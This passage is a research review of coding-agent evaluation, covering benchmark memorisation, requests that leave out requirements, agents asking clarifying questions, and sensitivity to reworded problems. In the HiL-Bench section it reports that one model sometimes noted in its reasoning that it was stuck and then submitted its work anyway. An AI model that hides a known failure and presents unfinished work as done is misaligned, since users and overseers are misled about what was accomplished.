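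New names lowered scores the most. On their own, they lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score as much as the full disguise did, and they accounted for 7.4 of the 8.4 points that GPT-5.1 lost. Rewording the issue made no difference to either GPT model's score, so its exact wording was probably not an important memory cue for them.

The comparison between levels is slightly unfair, because the names changed throughout the project while the reordering and rewriting affected only a few files. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote code more widely, for example by swapping the branches of conditions and inserting code that never runs, but kept the file names and most identifiers. They tested 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark on 54 tasks, including some combinations with Claude Opus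 4.5. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in only 6 of the 16 combinations. Widespread rewriting can hurt an agent, but it often has little effect if the familiar names remain.

SchrodingerRepo also raised the average number of actions the agents took per task, from 20 to 33 for GPT-5.1, from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen and colleagues classified the extra actions of the last two models. More than 80% were exploration, such as listing folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments, and the rest were editing and testing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash explored the most and lost the fewest points, perhaps because exploring made up for some of what it could no longer recall.

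In one Django task, a method that Django generates automatically was overwriting a method written by the user. With the original names, the agent searched `django/db/models/`, soon found the responsible line and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised version, that folder was named `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/`, and the agent took 217 actions to produce the same patch. Since it still found the fix, what it lost may have been its knowledge of where things are in Django.

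### Testing the disguise on new tasks

The disguise might also make a project harder for someone who had never seen it. For instance, `LedgerSuite` is a less helpful name than `QuerySet` for a class that deals with database queries. As a control, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 held-out tasks from March 2026. It solved 17.27% of them, or 19 tasks, both with the original code and with the full disguise.

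This is the best evidence that memory caused much of the drop on SWE-bench Verified. If the disguise had simply made the code harder to work with, the score on new tasks should have fallen too. GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 points on Verified, and a drop of that size on the new tasks would have eliminated 12 of its 19 successes, which would have been hard to miss. The number of actions also fits this explanation, since it rose by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks.

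However, the control cannot rule out a smaller effect. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportion on the new tasks would be four or five solutions, and chance could hide a difference of that size. The new tasks were also very hard for this model, and the few it solved may have been ones where names mattered little. The control did not include the other three models. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025 and the rest are small or low-cost versions, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of December 2026.

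Memory of individual fixes also probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Even on the new tasks, the model had to read 22% more text when the code was disguised. The increase was greater in widely used, long-established projects, where a model can know the codebase without having seen the particular fix. Chen and colleagues also tried the disguise on three other codebases, using 144 questions that didn't involve fixing a bug. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, mainly because of the new names, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's barely changed. Some of the damage on Verified may therefore have come from losing names that helped the model understand or navigate the code.

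*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also altered the Verified projects while preserving their behaviour, but it had no control, so its results are much harder to interpret. The average resolution rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 75.2% to 63.2%. However, the alterations created extra work by routing imports through a chain of additional files, moving constants into separate data files, and placing near-copies of the file that needed fixing beside it. A developer new to the project would have found the altered version harder too, so the drop does not measure how much the models had relied on memory.

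### Memory in answers to questions about code

Researchers can also look for memory by withholding the code altogether. In May 2026, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, asked four models questions about ten of the SWE-bench projects under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model saw only the question. In the code-only condition, it could explore the project, but without any comments or documentation. In the documented condition, it had access to everything. GPT-5.4 graded the accuracy, completeness and specificity of each answer, and combined them into a score from 0 to 1. The averages for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 were:

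| Type of question | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable from the code (528) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Written from the documentation (100) | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

On questions that the code could answer, the models did almost as well on average without the documentation. Access to the code mattered far more than access to the documentation.

A closed-book score of 0.50 may overstate how much the models remembered. One question names four functions in SymPy, a mathematics library, and asks where SymPy calls the first, `ipartfrac`, and how the data then pass through the other three. A model could earn some marks there with an educated guess. The grading also rewarded answers that merely sounded specific. On the documentation questions, the models' closed-book answers averaged between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5 for specificity, but only 2.4 to 3.3 for accuracy.

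Some of the gain from opening the code could also come from memory, because the code-only version kept all the original names and a model exploring the project might recognize one. Zhang and colleagues did not test renamed code. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have scored higher because it wrote the questions and reference answers, which no human checked.

In *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, March 2026), two models scored higher on programming questions posted before their training cutoffs than on later ones. The researchers collected 1,318 questions about Java projects from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 482 of them. The models first answered without seeing the code, and were graded from 1 to 10 against the answer the questioner had accepted. Claude averaged 6.59 on the older questions and 5.44 on the newer ones,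 while GPT-4o averaged 6.97 and 5.97. Some answers matched the accepted ones almost word for word.

When Claude could retrieve material from the projects, its averages rose to 7.00 on the earlier questions and 5.68 on the later ones, so a gap remained even with access to the code. The later questions may have been harder, perhaps because they concerned newer versions of the software. Both models date from 2024, but the experiment shows that recall can raise scores on ordinary questions about code as well as on bug fixes.

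### Why OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. One reason was that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. The other was that many tests rejected correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

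Flawed tasks and contamination make each other worse. A model that works only from the issue and the code will usually fail a flawed task, while a model that remembers the original fix may know a detail that the tests require but the issue leaves out. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The engineers found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that didn't remember the fixes would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was only about three points lower, so further gains could easily have come from models having seen more of the answers.

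OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its probing had found fewer and milder signs of recall there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. It later withdrew that recommendation after finding too many broken tasks. According to *SWE Atlas*, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened several versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorization and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores. Screening can remove tasks whose fixes a model has memorized, but the model will still be more familiar with Django than with a company's private code.

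## Requests that leave out information

People often give a coding agent little more than a description of the problem. Benchmark tasks usually contain much more, because they come from reports that developers wrote for one another. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening prompts from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of the real prompts, 88% gave only the problem, or the problem plus incidental details such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks.

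The true gap may be smaller because the 718 prompts are first messages, and users can add details later in the session. Kim and colleagues also excluded 871 requests because it was unclear whether users had written them. Most of these were plans drafted by Claude Code, which probably contained more detail than a typed request.

### One task, several requests

Kim and colleagues used a paired test to measure how much the missing information hurts performance. They made several versions of each benchmark task, changing only the request.

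GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each original description into categories. For a bug, these were the observed problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the environment (such as software versions), and anything else. For a feature, they were the requested feature, the motivation for it, and anything else. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the text in the casual, direct style of most real prompts, without changing code or error messages. Leaving out categories produced sparser requests. Kim and colleagues kept 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests that had text in every category. One of the shortest requests is to add a `skip-checks` option to Django's `runserver` command, with no reason given.

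Seven models attempted every task three times with the original description and three times with a sparse request. All seven did worse with the sparse requests, by 6.4 points on average. The drop ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. Six of the seven models took more steps when the request was sparse, but only 1.8% more on average, so they did little extra searching for the missing information.

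To see which information mattered, Kim and colleagues removed one category after another and tested four of the models at each stage. The last column gives the average change in the resolution rate, rounded to whole points.

| Information | In real prompts | In benchmark tasks | Change when removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fix: desired behaviour | 5% | 74% | −8 |
| Bug fix: reproduction steps | 9% | 67% | −1 |
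| Bug fix: environment | 3% | 26% | +1 |
| Bug fix: anything else | 27% | 48% | −2 |
| Feature: motivation | 9% | 96% | −3 |
| Feature: anything else | 30% | 53% | +1 |

Only the desired behaviour had a clear effect in all four models. Motivation added 7.1 points to DeepSeek V4 Flash's score and between 1.8 and 2.8 points to the other three models' scores, but none of those smaller differences was statistically significant. Reproduction steps and environment details made no measurable difference. An agent with a command line can plausibly do without them, because it can check the installed versions and write its own script to trigger the bug. But Kim and colleagues removed these details while the request still included the desired behaviour, so the details might matter more without it.

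The style of a request hardly mattered. One change reworded the full description casually but, unlike the others, kept all its information. It left the average bug-fix rate unchanged and lowered the feature rate by 1.8 points, and none of the eight comparisons was statistically significant.

The 8 points for desired behaviour may overstate what an ordinary user would gain by adding a sentence about it. Kim and colleagues merged SWE-Bench Pro's list of requirements, which the hidden tests check, into the description before sorting it. Removing the desired behaviour could therefore remove an exact detail that the tests enforce but a real user wouldn't care about. They also did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at inferring what a user wants.

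*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found a much larger loss after removing information from SWE-bench Verified issues. Across 700 shortened issues, the success rate of Seed OSS 36B, a fairly small open model, fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and other evidence of the failure were most strongly associated with success, and expected behaviour less so, although the margins of error overlapped. These findings are compatible with the seemingly opposite RealSWE result because Kim and colleagues always left the observed problem in the request, often with its error message, and so did not measure the effect of removing it.

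### How detailed a prompt needs to be

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) studied problem descriptions ranging from almost nothing to complete. They used short, self-contained problems that the model solves by writing a single function.

For each problem, the researchers defined a minimal prompt and a maximally detailed one. The minimal prompt contains only the function's opening line, with its names, and any code it depends on. The detailed prompt contains GPT-4.1's step-by-step description of a reference solution. The researchers then made 39 intermediate prompts by summarizing the full description in 10 to 200 words, keeping a random share of its paragraphs, or deleting a block of sentences. One prompt ranks below another if it has a lower word limit or keeps a smaller share of the text. The order is partial because neither of two prompts that keep different halves of the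 description ranks above the other.

They then asked whether more detail ever hurts. If it doesn't, the expected pass@1 with a less detailed prompt should be no higher than with a more detailed one. This mostly held. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% with the minimal prompt, 80% with a 50-word summary, 86% with 100 words and 92% with 200 words, but dropped to 86% with the full description.

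Parallel programming problems, where a program divides its work among several processor cores, needed more detail. On 60 such problems, the same model solved 48% with the minimal prompt, 80% with a 200-word summary and 97% with the full description. It solved 67% with the benchmark's original prompts.

The 30-point gain can't all be attributed to requirements missing from the original prompts. One original prompt, for example, asks for the running totals of a list and gives a sample input and output, which is enough to define the task. The detailed version adds a redundant cue about the method, explaining how to divide the list among processors and combine the results. The gain therefore suggests that the model needed help with parallel programming. The 97% is also partly a result of the study's design, because Zi and colleagues edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 detailed prompts until this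 same model could pass them.

Longer summaries more often described inputs and outputs, unusual cases and the steps of a solution. Zi and colleagues suggest that these details help most, but they did not remove the details one at a time, so any of them could be responsible for the gain. All eight models they tested date from 2024.

### What beginners leave out

The detailed prompts in that experiment came from a model that had seen the solution. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied prompts by people who had to decide what to include. Their data, from early 2023, contain 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a few example inputs and outputs and described the function to code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model for programming. The model received the description and the function's opening line, but not the examples.

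In one problem, the function had to calculate a shopping bill from a tax rate and a list of items with their quantities and prices. Six eggs at 0.99, one carton of milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 come to 14.43 before tax. A 7% tax brings the total to 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44. One student described the whole calculation without mentioning rounding, and the resulting code failed. After the student added a sentence about two decimal places, the new code passed.

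Experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a prompt for each problem should contain. The shopping bill problem had eight clues, including the structure of the list, the multiplication of price by quantity, and the rounding. The teachers then tracked which clues each student added, removed or reworded over 290 series of attempts.

Students' last prompts succeeded 90% of the time when they contained every clue and 29% of the time when one or more were missing. Lucchetti and colleagues also gave these prompts to newer models. GPT-4o's pass@1 was 86% with all the clues and 46% when any were missing, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 57% and 16%. GPT-4o could evidently infer some of the missing information. Sometimes the names in the function's opening line supplied a missing clue.

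These differences do not measure the effect of the clues alone. Students who include every clue may also write more clearly or have been working on easier problems. The teachers also chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, so some link between clues and success was inevitable. Students' edits between attempts are better evidence. Some students kept editing a prompt and returning to the same wrong result. Only 30% of the series of attempts with such a loop ended in success, compared with 72% of the others. About two thirds of the edits in these loops only reworded clues or changed their level of detail.

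Lucchetti and colleagues found that correcting students' technical vocabulary never produced a statistically reliable improvement in any of three models, although students and teachers often blame vocabulary rather than missing information. The study swapped terms in 953 prompts, for instance replacing "word" with "string", the standard term for a piece of text. Some swaps from correct to incorrect terms lowered the success rate. One of these replaced "return" with "print", which also changes the meaning, since a function can print a value without returning it.

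The wording of issues also predicted little in a much larger study of coding agents. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed 45,769 repository tasks that Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted, usually several times each. They tried to predict which tasks it would solve at least once. Predictions based on features of the issue text, such as its length and the number of ambiguous pronouns, scored 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on features of the correct fix, such as how many lines it deleted and how scattered the changes were, scored 0.85. Adding the text features to those of the fix and the repository barely improved the predictions.

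The text did matter more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one text feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of these tasks, compared with 27% of the easiest and 7% of the hardest. Floor and ceiling effects would produce this pattern, because the model solved half of all tasks on every attempt and a third on none. But Al-Haque and Johnson measured how complex and ambiguous the writing was, not which facts it contained. A short, clear issue that leaves out a crucial requirement would look easy by these measures.

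### Benchmark failures caused by missing requirements

Some benchmark tasks, like the pylint task described earlier, leave out a requirement that their tests check. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) audited all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together about two thirds of the set. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required behaviour, names or files that the request never mentioned.

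One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the program could not read an application's name, the test required it to use the name of the application's folder without the `.app` ending, so `Sample.app` should appear as `Sample`. The request did not mention dropping the ending, and even included an instruction to preserve names exactly as returned. Every system that attempted the original version failed, but all five that attempted a version stating the rule succeeded.

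Dan and colleagues repaired 119 of the 141 tasks, mostly by adding a short statement of an exact value, name or behaviour. They discarded the other 22. To check that a revised request was sufficient, they had a second engineer solve the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original request or the reference fix.

On the remaining 642 tasks, scores ranged from 87.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 99.4% for Claude Opus 5. On the 51 hardest, Opus 5 solved 98.0% and Haiku 5.5 solved 52.9%. The strongest models can therefore do nearly all of this work when the request is complete and the grading is fair.

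Missing information accounts for only some of the earlier failures. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main fault was in the grading software or the test environment, and removing bad tasks raises scores even if no model improves. The models may also have memorized some of the fixes, which were public before the models were released. The clearest evidence that missing information caused failures comes from 27 tasks with repaired requests. Before the repairs, every system had failed 18 of them, and all the leading systems now solve 15. Some earlier failures that looked like limits of the models therefore happened because the models had to guess what the tests required.

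### What the repository can supply

Nobody checks every request for missing details before a developer sends it, so an agent has to fill some gaps itself. Whether it can depends on where the missing fact is. If a request to add a date to a report doesn't give the format, but every other report in the project uses the same date format, the agent can find it by reading the code. But if a shop's owner wants free delivery on orders above 40 pounds, and neither the request nor any file mentions that figure, the agent can't work it out, however well it reasons.

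A sentence giving the date format would therefore be a redundant cue, and a sentence giving the delivery threshold would be an informative one. The distinction is not always clear. Rounding a bill to two decimal places is a reasonable guess, but a user might want the unrounded figure. Teams can record some unwritten facts in the repository, for example in a context file, which holds standing instructions that a coding agent reads when it starts work.

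Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) examined how well agents work out requirements that developers left implicit in *SWE-RPG*. They collected 163 recent tasks from 31 Python and Java projects and kept the original requests. They used GPT-5.4 to compare each request with the repository and the developers' fix, and to list the points a programmer would need to settle. The model looked for six categories of points, drawn from interviews with ten experienced engineers, including the intended scope, business rules, technical context and naming conventions. A model and two of the researchers checked the lists, which then averaged 4.5 points per task.

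One task came from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data. The request described a bug in which importing tab-separated files removed spaces at the beginning and end of values, even when the user had turned that option off. It left out whether the fix should also affect comma-separated files, which the same part of the program handles. The correct fix changes only how tab-separated files are imported.

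Zhou and colleagues tested six models in three agent programs, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The average resolution rate was 31.5%, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, reached 49.7%. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge from the record of each failed run where it first went wrong. In most combinations, the most common cause of failure was missing an implicit requirement. This accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, compared with 5.5% to 17.8% for faulty planning. Agents usually got the general aim right but more often missed details about how the project organized its code and data.

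Two choices in the method could inflate the share of failures that Zhou and colleagues attribute to requirements. They assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong, and the first stage is understanding the requirements. They also derived the implicit requirements partly from the finished fix, so some may be decisions that nobody could have inferred from the request and the original code. The agents had no one to ask, so an agent that missed one of these requirements did not necessarily overlook anything.

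### When the agent can ask

Asking is the only reliable way to obtain a fact that only the user knows. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask. They took 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database-query tasks, and created three to five gaps in each. One software task, for instance, no longer gave the value a program should use when it cannot read its input. One database task was to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick". About a fifth of the gaps were contradictions, where the agent had to notice and report that part of the request could not be true.

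Trinh and colleagues kept a gap only if an agent could neither find nor plausibly guess the missing fact. As a check, they required that models solve each task at most 5% of the time without asking questions. Agents could use a tool to ask questions of a language model, which gave the missing fact if the question was specific enough. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

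| Model | Software, all facts given | Software, had to ask | Database, all facts given | Database, had to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 39.3% |

The models were capable of most of these tasks but rarely obtained the facts they needed. The scores understate how well they asked questions, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. If an agent had a one-in-three chance of filling each of four gaps, independently, it would fill all four only about 1% of the time. In the software tasks, the agents' questions filled between 24% and 36% of the gaps. These rates are still poor, and the reasons differed between models. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote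 in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

Models did much better when they had to ask questions first. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had one model read a shortened issue and write questions. GPT-5, playing the user, answered them from the full issue, and Seed OSS 36B then tried to fix the bug. Across 250 issues, Seed OSS 36B solved 22.4% without answers, 35.6% when GPT-5 also wrote the questions, and 41.6% with the full issue. GPT-5's questions recovered about two thirds of what was lost by shortening the issue. This was an easier test of asking than HiL-Bench because the model did not have to decide whether to ask, and one good answer could be enough.

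The questions must also be ones the user can answer. Someone who reports a bug can usually copy an error message or give a version number, but may not know in what order the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to ask relevant and answerable questions. The success rate with its questions was 36.8%, about the same as with GPT-5's, but it asked 3.0 questions per issue while GPT-5 asked 5.1. When they left answerability out of the training, the rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions.

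How much clarification helps depends on what information is missing. In *AM-Bench* (2026), clarification produced an estimated gain of about 15 points when the goal was incomplete or ambiguous, but only about 3 points when the problem was with a constraint on how to do the work. The gains varied more with the agent software than with the model inside it, so the design of a coding tool may affect how useful its questions are.

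Some gaps become visible only after work has begun, so questions asked at the start miss them. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see only the request in Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, its questions filled 11% of the gaps. When it could also explore the database and run queries, they filled 61%. Models can also learn to ask better questions. After Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B for useful questions and penalized irrelevant ones, it filled more gaps and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks.

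## The same problem reworded or surrounded by distractions

When Kim and colleagues reworded full task descriptions in a casual style but kept every requirement, coding agents did about as well as before. Several other experiments found much larger drops in performance from changes that were also meant to preserve the task, but some of those changes altered it.

Here is a short programming problem:

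> Write `has_close(numbers, limit)`, which returns True if any two numbers in the list are less than `limit` apart.

For the list 1, 5, 9, 5.2 and a limit of 0.5, the function returns True, because 5 and 5.2 are only 0.2 apart. As a story, the same problem becomes:

> A harbour can dock one ship at a time. Write `has_close(numbers, limit)`, where `numbers` holds the hours at which ships arrive and `limit` is the time one ship needs to dock. Return True if any two ships arrive less than `limit` hours apart.

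It can also carry an irrelevant detail:

> Write `has_close(numbers, limit)`, which returns True if any two numbers in the list are less than `limit` apart. The numbers are temperatures from a weather station that opened in 1962.

The same program solves all three versions. But if the extra sentence were "The list is in increasing order", which looks just as harmless, a simpler program that compares only neighbouring numbers would also be correct. That program would fail on the list above, where 5 and 5.2 are not neighbours, so an experimenter who kept the old tests would wrongly count a correct answer as the model's failure.

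### Deleting hints that the prompt repeats

An early study of this kind, *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation* (Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski, 2023), deleted redundant cues from prompts. It divided each problem into three "blocks of influence": the function's name, the description and the examples. The researchers replaced the name with `func`, deleted keywords from the description, or deleted the examples. Their software deleted a keyword only if a similar word or matching information, such as the type of an input, remained elsewhere.

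They tested five families of models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners. None of the models reasoned before answering. The strongest was Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, with these pass@1 scores:

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.4% | 60.1% |
| Function renamed `func` | 44.5% | 57.9% |
| One keyword deleted | 36.0% | 56.0% |
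| All removable keywords deleted | 37.1% | 52.1% |
| Examples deleted | 41.4% | 48.8% |
| Function renamed and all removable keywords deleted | 24.2% | 47.2% |

One problem was to combine two strings of 0s and 1s by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they match. In the prompt's example, "010" and "110" give "100". Bloom, another of the models, solved the problem from the full description. When words such as "binary" and "string" were removed, it treated the inputs as the ordinary numbers ten and one hundred and ten. By coincidence, XOR on those two numbers also gives 100, so the example could not expose the mistake. For "11" and "10", Bloom's code would return "1" instead of "01". The function's opening line still said that both inputs were strings, so a careful programmer would not have needed the missing words.

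The altered problems may not all have remained complete. To check, Mouselinos and colleagues had Codex calculate how probable the text of 200 problems was before and after the changes. Even the most heavily altered versions scored about 95% similarity to the originals. This shows that the text still read naturally, but not that it still contained enough information to determine the answer.

### Swapping words for synonyms

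Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, made much smaller changes to the problems. They took 750 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, all of which GPT-4o had solved in their original wording. GPT-4o then replaced one, two or three keywords in each with synonyms and tried to solve the problems again. It solved 694 with one synonym, 682 with two and 680 with three. The study did not test reasoning models.

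Jo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was relying on memory instead of reasoning, but ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the loss. They tested only problems that GPT-4o had just solved, so its score could only fall, and they did not rerun the original wording for comparison. The number solved fell by 56 with the first synonym and by only 14 more with the next two. Lucky successes that failed to repeat would produce this pattern, but so would a large effect from the first synonym, which replaced the most important keyword.

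Some synonyms may also have changed the task. In programming, a "substring" is an unbroken piece of text, while a "subsequence" can skip characters, so swapping one for the other creates a different problem. The researchers chose synonyms by hand for 25 problems and found similar results, but that is a small sample.

### New stories and added constraints

In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 LeetCode problems in seven ways, such as turning them into stories or adding constraints that were meant to be irrelevant. They tested nine models, including two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can do so.

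The study's overall scores don't match its scores by difficulty. It reports that Qwen2.5-Coder solved 79.7% of the stories, a gain of 20.7 points, but the scores for easy, medium and hard problems imply an overall score of 61%, a gain of 2 points. The table below uses the scores by difficulty.

| Model | Original problems solved, of 100 | As stories | With added constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
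| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 94 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 41 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 88 | 81 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 71 | 67 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 61 | 43 |

All of these models except Claude lost little or nothing on the stories. Flaws introduced by the rewriting cannot easily explain Claude's result, since a 7-billion-parameter model solved 67 of the same stories. Roh and colleagues found that Claude's code became simpler and lost its explanatory comments. In another set of rewrites, which presented the problems as games, Claude had to count passengers over 60, and its program looked for each passenger's age one character too far along in the record.

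The added constraints hurt performance more, but they probably changed some of the tasks. One stated that the input is a palindrome, which, like the sorted list above, could permit a simpler program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded how well the rewrites preserved the original logic on a scale from 1 to 10, and the stories averaged 8.9 while the added constraints averaged 3.8. Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting, and it could solve only 19 of the 100 original problems itself. Two other kinds of rewrite deliberately changed the goal, for example from finding a maximum to finding a minimum, and often kept the old tests, so they don't measure the effect of rewording.

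Rewriting a problem as a story can even help models solve it. In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) gave 11 models ten attempts at each problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 67.6% of a set of contest problems at least once when given stories, and 60.0% when given the original text. However, the model that wrote each story first chose a suitable type of algorithm, so the story could contain a hint about the method. The ten attempts also used five different stories, which may have produced a wider range of solutions than ten attempts at one text.

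Clearly irrelevant text has had mixed effects outside programming. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) added 60 irrelevant sentences to arithmetic word problems. DeepSeek-R1's success rate within five attempts fell from 75% to 50%, and o1's from 50% to 45%, but each figure comes from only 20 problems. In *Brittlebench* (2026), padding the prompt lowered GPT-5's average across several benchmarks by about 5 points, while Claude Opus 4.5's average changed by less than half a point.

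### Easy problems that look like famous ones

Malek and colleagues also tested what happens when familiar wording points to the wrong answer. They used logic puzzles and brainteasers rather than programming problems, and made small edits to 97 well-known ones so that the answers became obvious.

One puzzle concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, though proving this takes some work. The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which leaves all the chameleons maroon.

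Every model did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o's score fell from 75% to 20%, and the score of o3, a reasoning model, fell from 88% to 74%. To test whether the models could follow the easier logic, the researchers rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
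| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison improved with the new setting, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the failures. In 22 of its 97 answers to the easy puzzles, o1 wrongly gave almost exactly the solution to the original. But the new setting recovered only a third of o1's loss, perhaps because a model can still associate a disguised puzzle with the original.

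*AlgoBench* (2026) similarly changes a programming problem's constraints so that the usual algorithm no longer works. Pass@1 fell by an average of 16.0% across five models. The changed problems may just be harder, but a second result suggests that the old solution influences models. When the prompt included the original problem as an example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the outdated algorithm in 30.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

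### Why casual wording did so little harm

The agents that Kim and colleagues tested differed from the models in the other experiments in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

They were newer, and all of them reasoned before acting. *CodeCrash* (2025) added misleading text to programs and found that newer and larger models resisted it better, with three reasoning models resisting it best. This explanation is incomplete, because o1 also reasons and still lost 27 points on the easy versions of the puzzles.

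Memorization may explain some of the losses elsewhere. GPT-4o did worse on more recent LeetCode problems of medium and high difficulty, which could be because it had memorized older ones or because the recent ones are harder. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on original and rewritten contest problems, and found that signs of leakage varied unpredictably across models and benchmark releases.

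The quality of the rewrites probably matters more. Kim and colleagues used a second model to check that each request kept its original meaning. Llama 3.1 8B's added constraints often failed this check.

Kim and colleagues' agents could also run code and correct their mistakes, while GPT-4o had one attempt at each LeetCode problem. Some evidence from mathematics supports this explanation. In *Magenta* (2026), paraphrasing the problems of a mathematics competition lowered one model's score from 90.0% to 86.7% and a smaller model's from 80.0% to 70.0%. When the models could check their work in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, both scored 100% on either wording. But the competition has only 30 problems, so paraphrasing lowered the first model's score by one problem and the smaller model's by three. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) found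 that when paraphrasing a theorem changed a model's translation into Lean, usually at least one of the two translations did not compile. Running the code would immediately reveal that kind of mistake, but not necessarily that the model had misread the task.

The evidence suggests that harmless rewording has little effect on recent coding agents, but that text resembling a different, well-known problem can still mislead reasoning models. Support for the second point comes mostly from puzzles and from models released by mid-2025.

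### Consistency in the newest models

Even the strongest models of late 2026 get some versions of easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, arranged in families of four. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the questions in a family.

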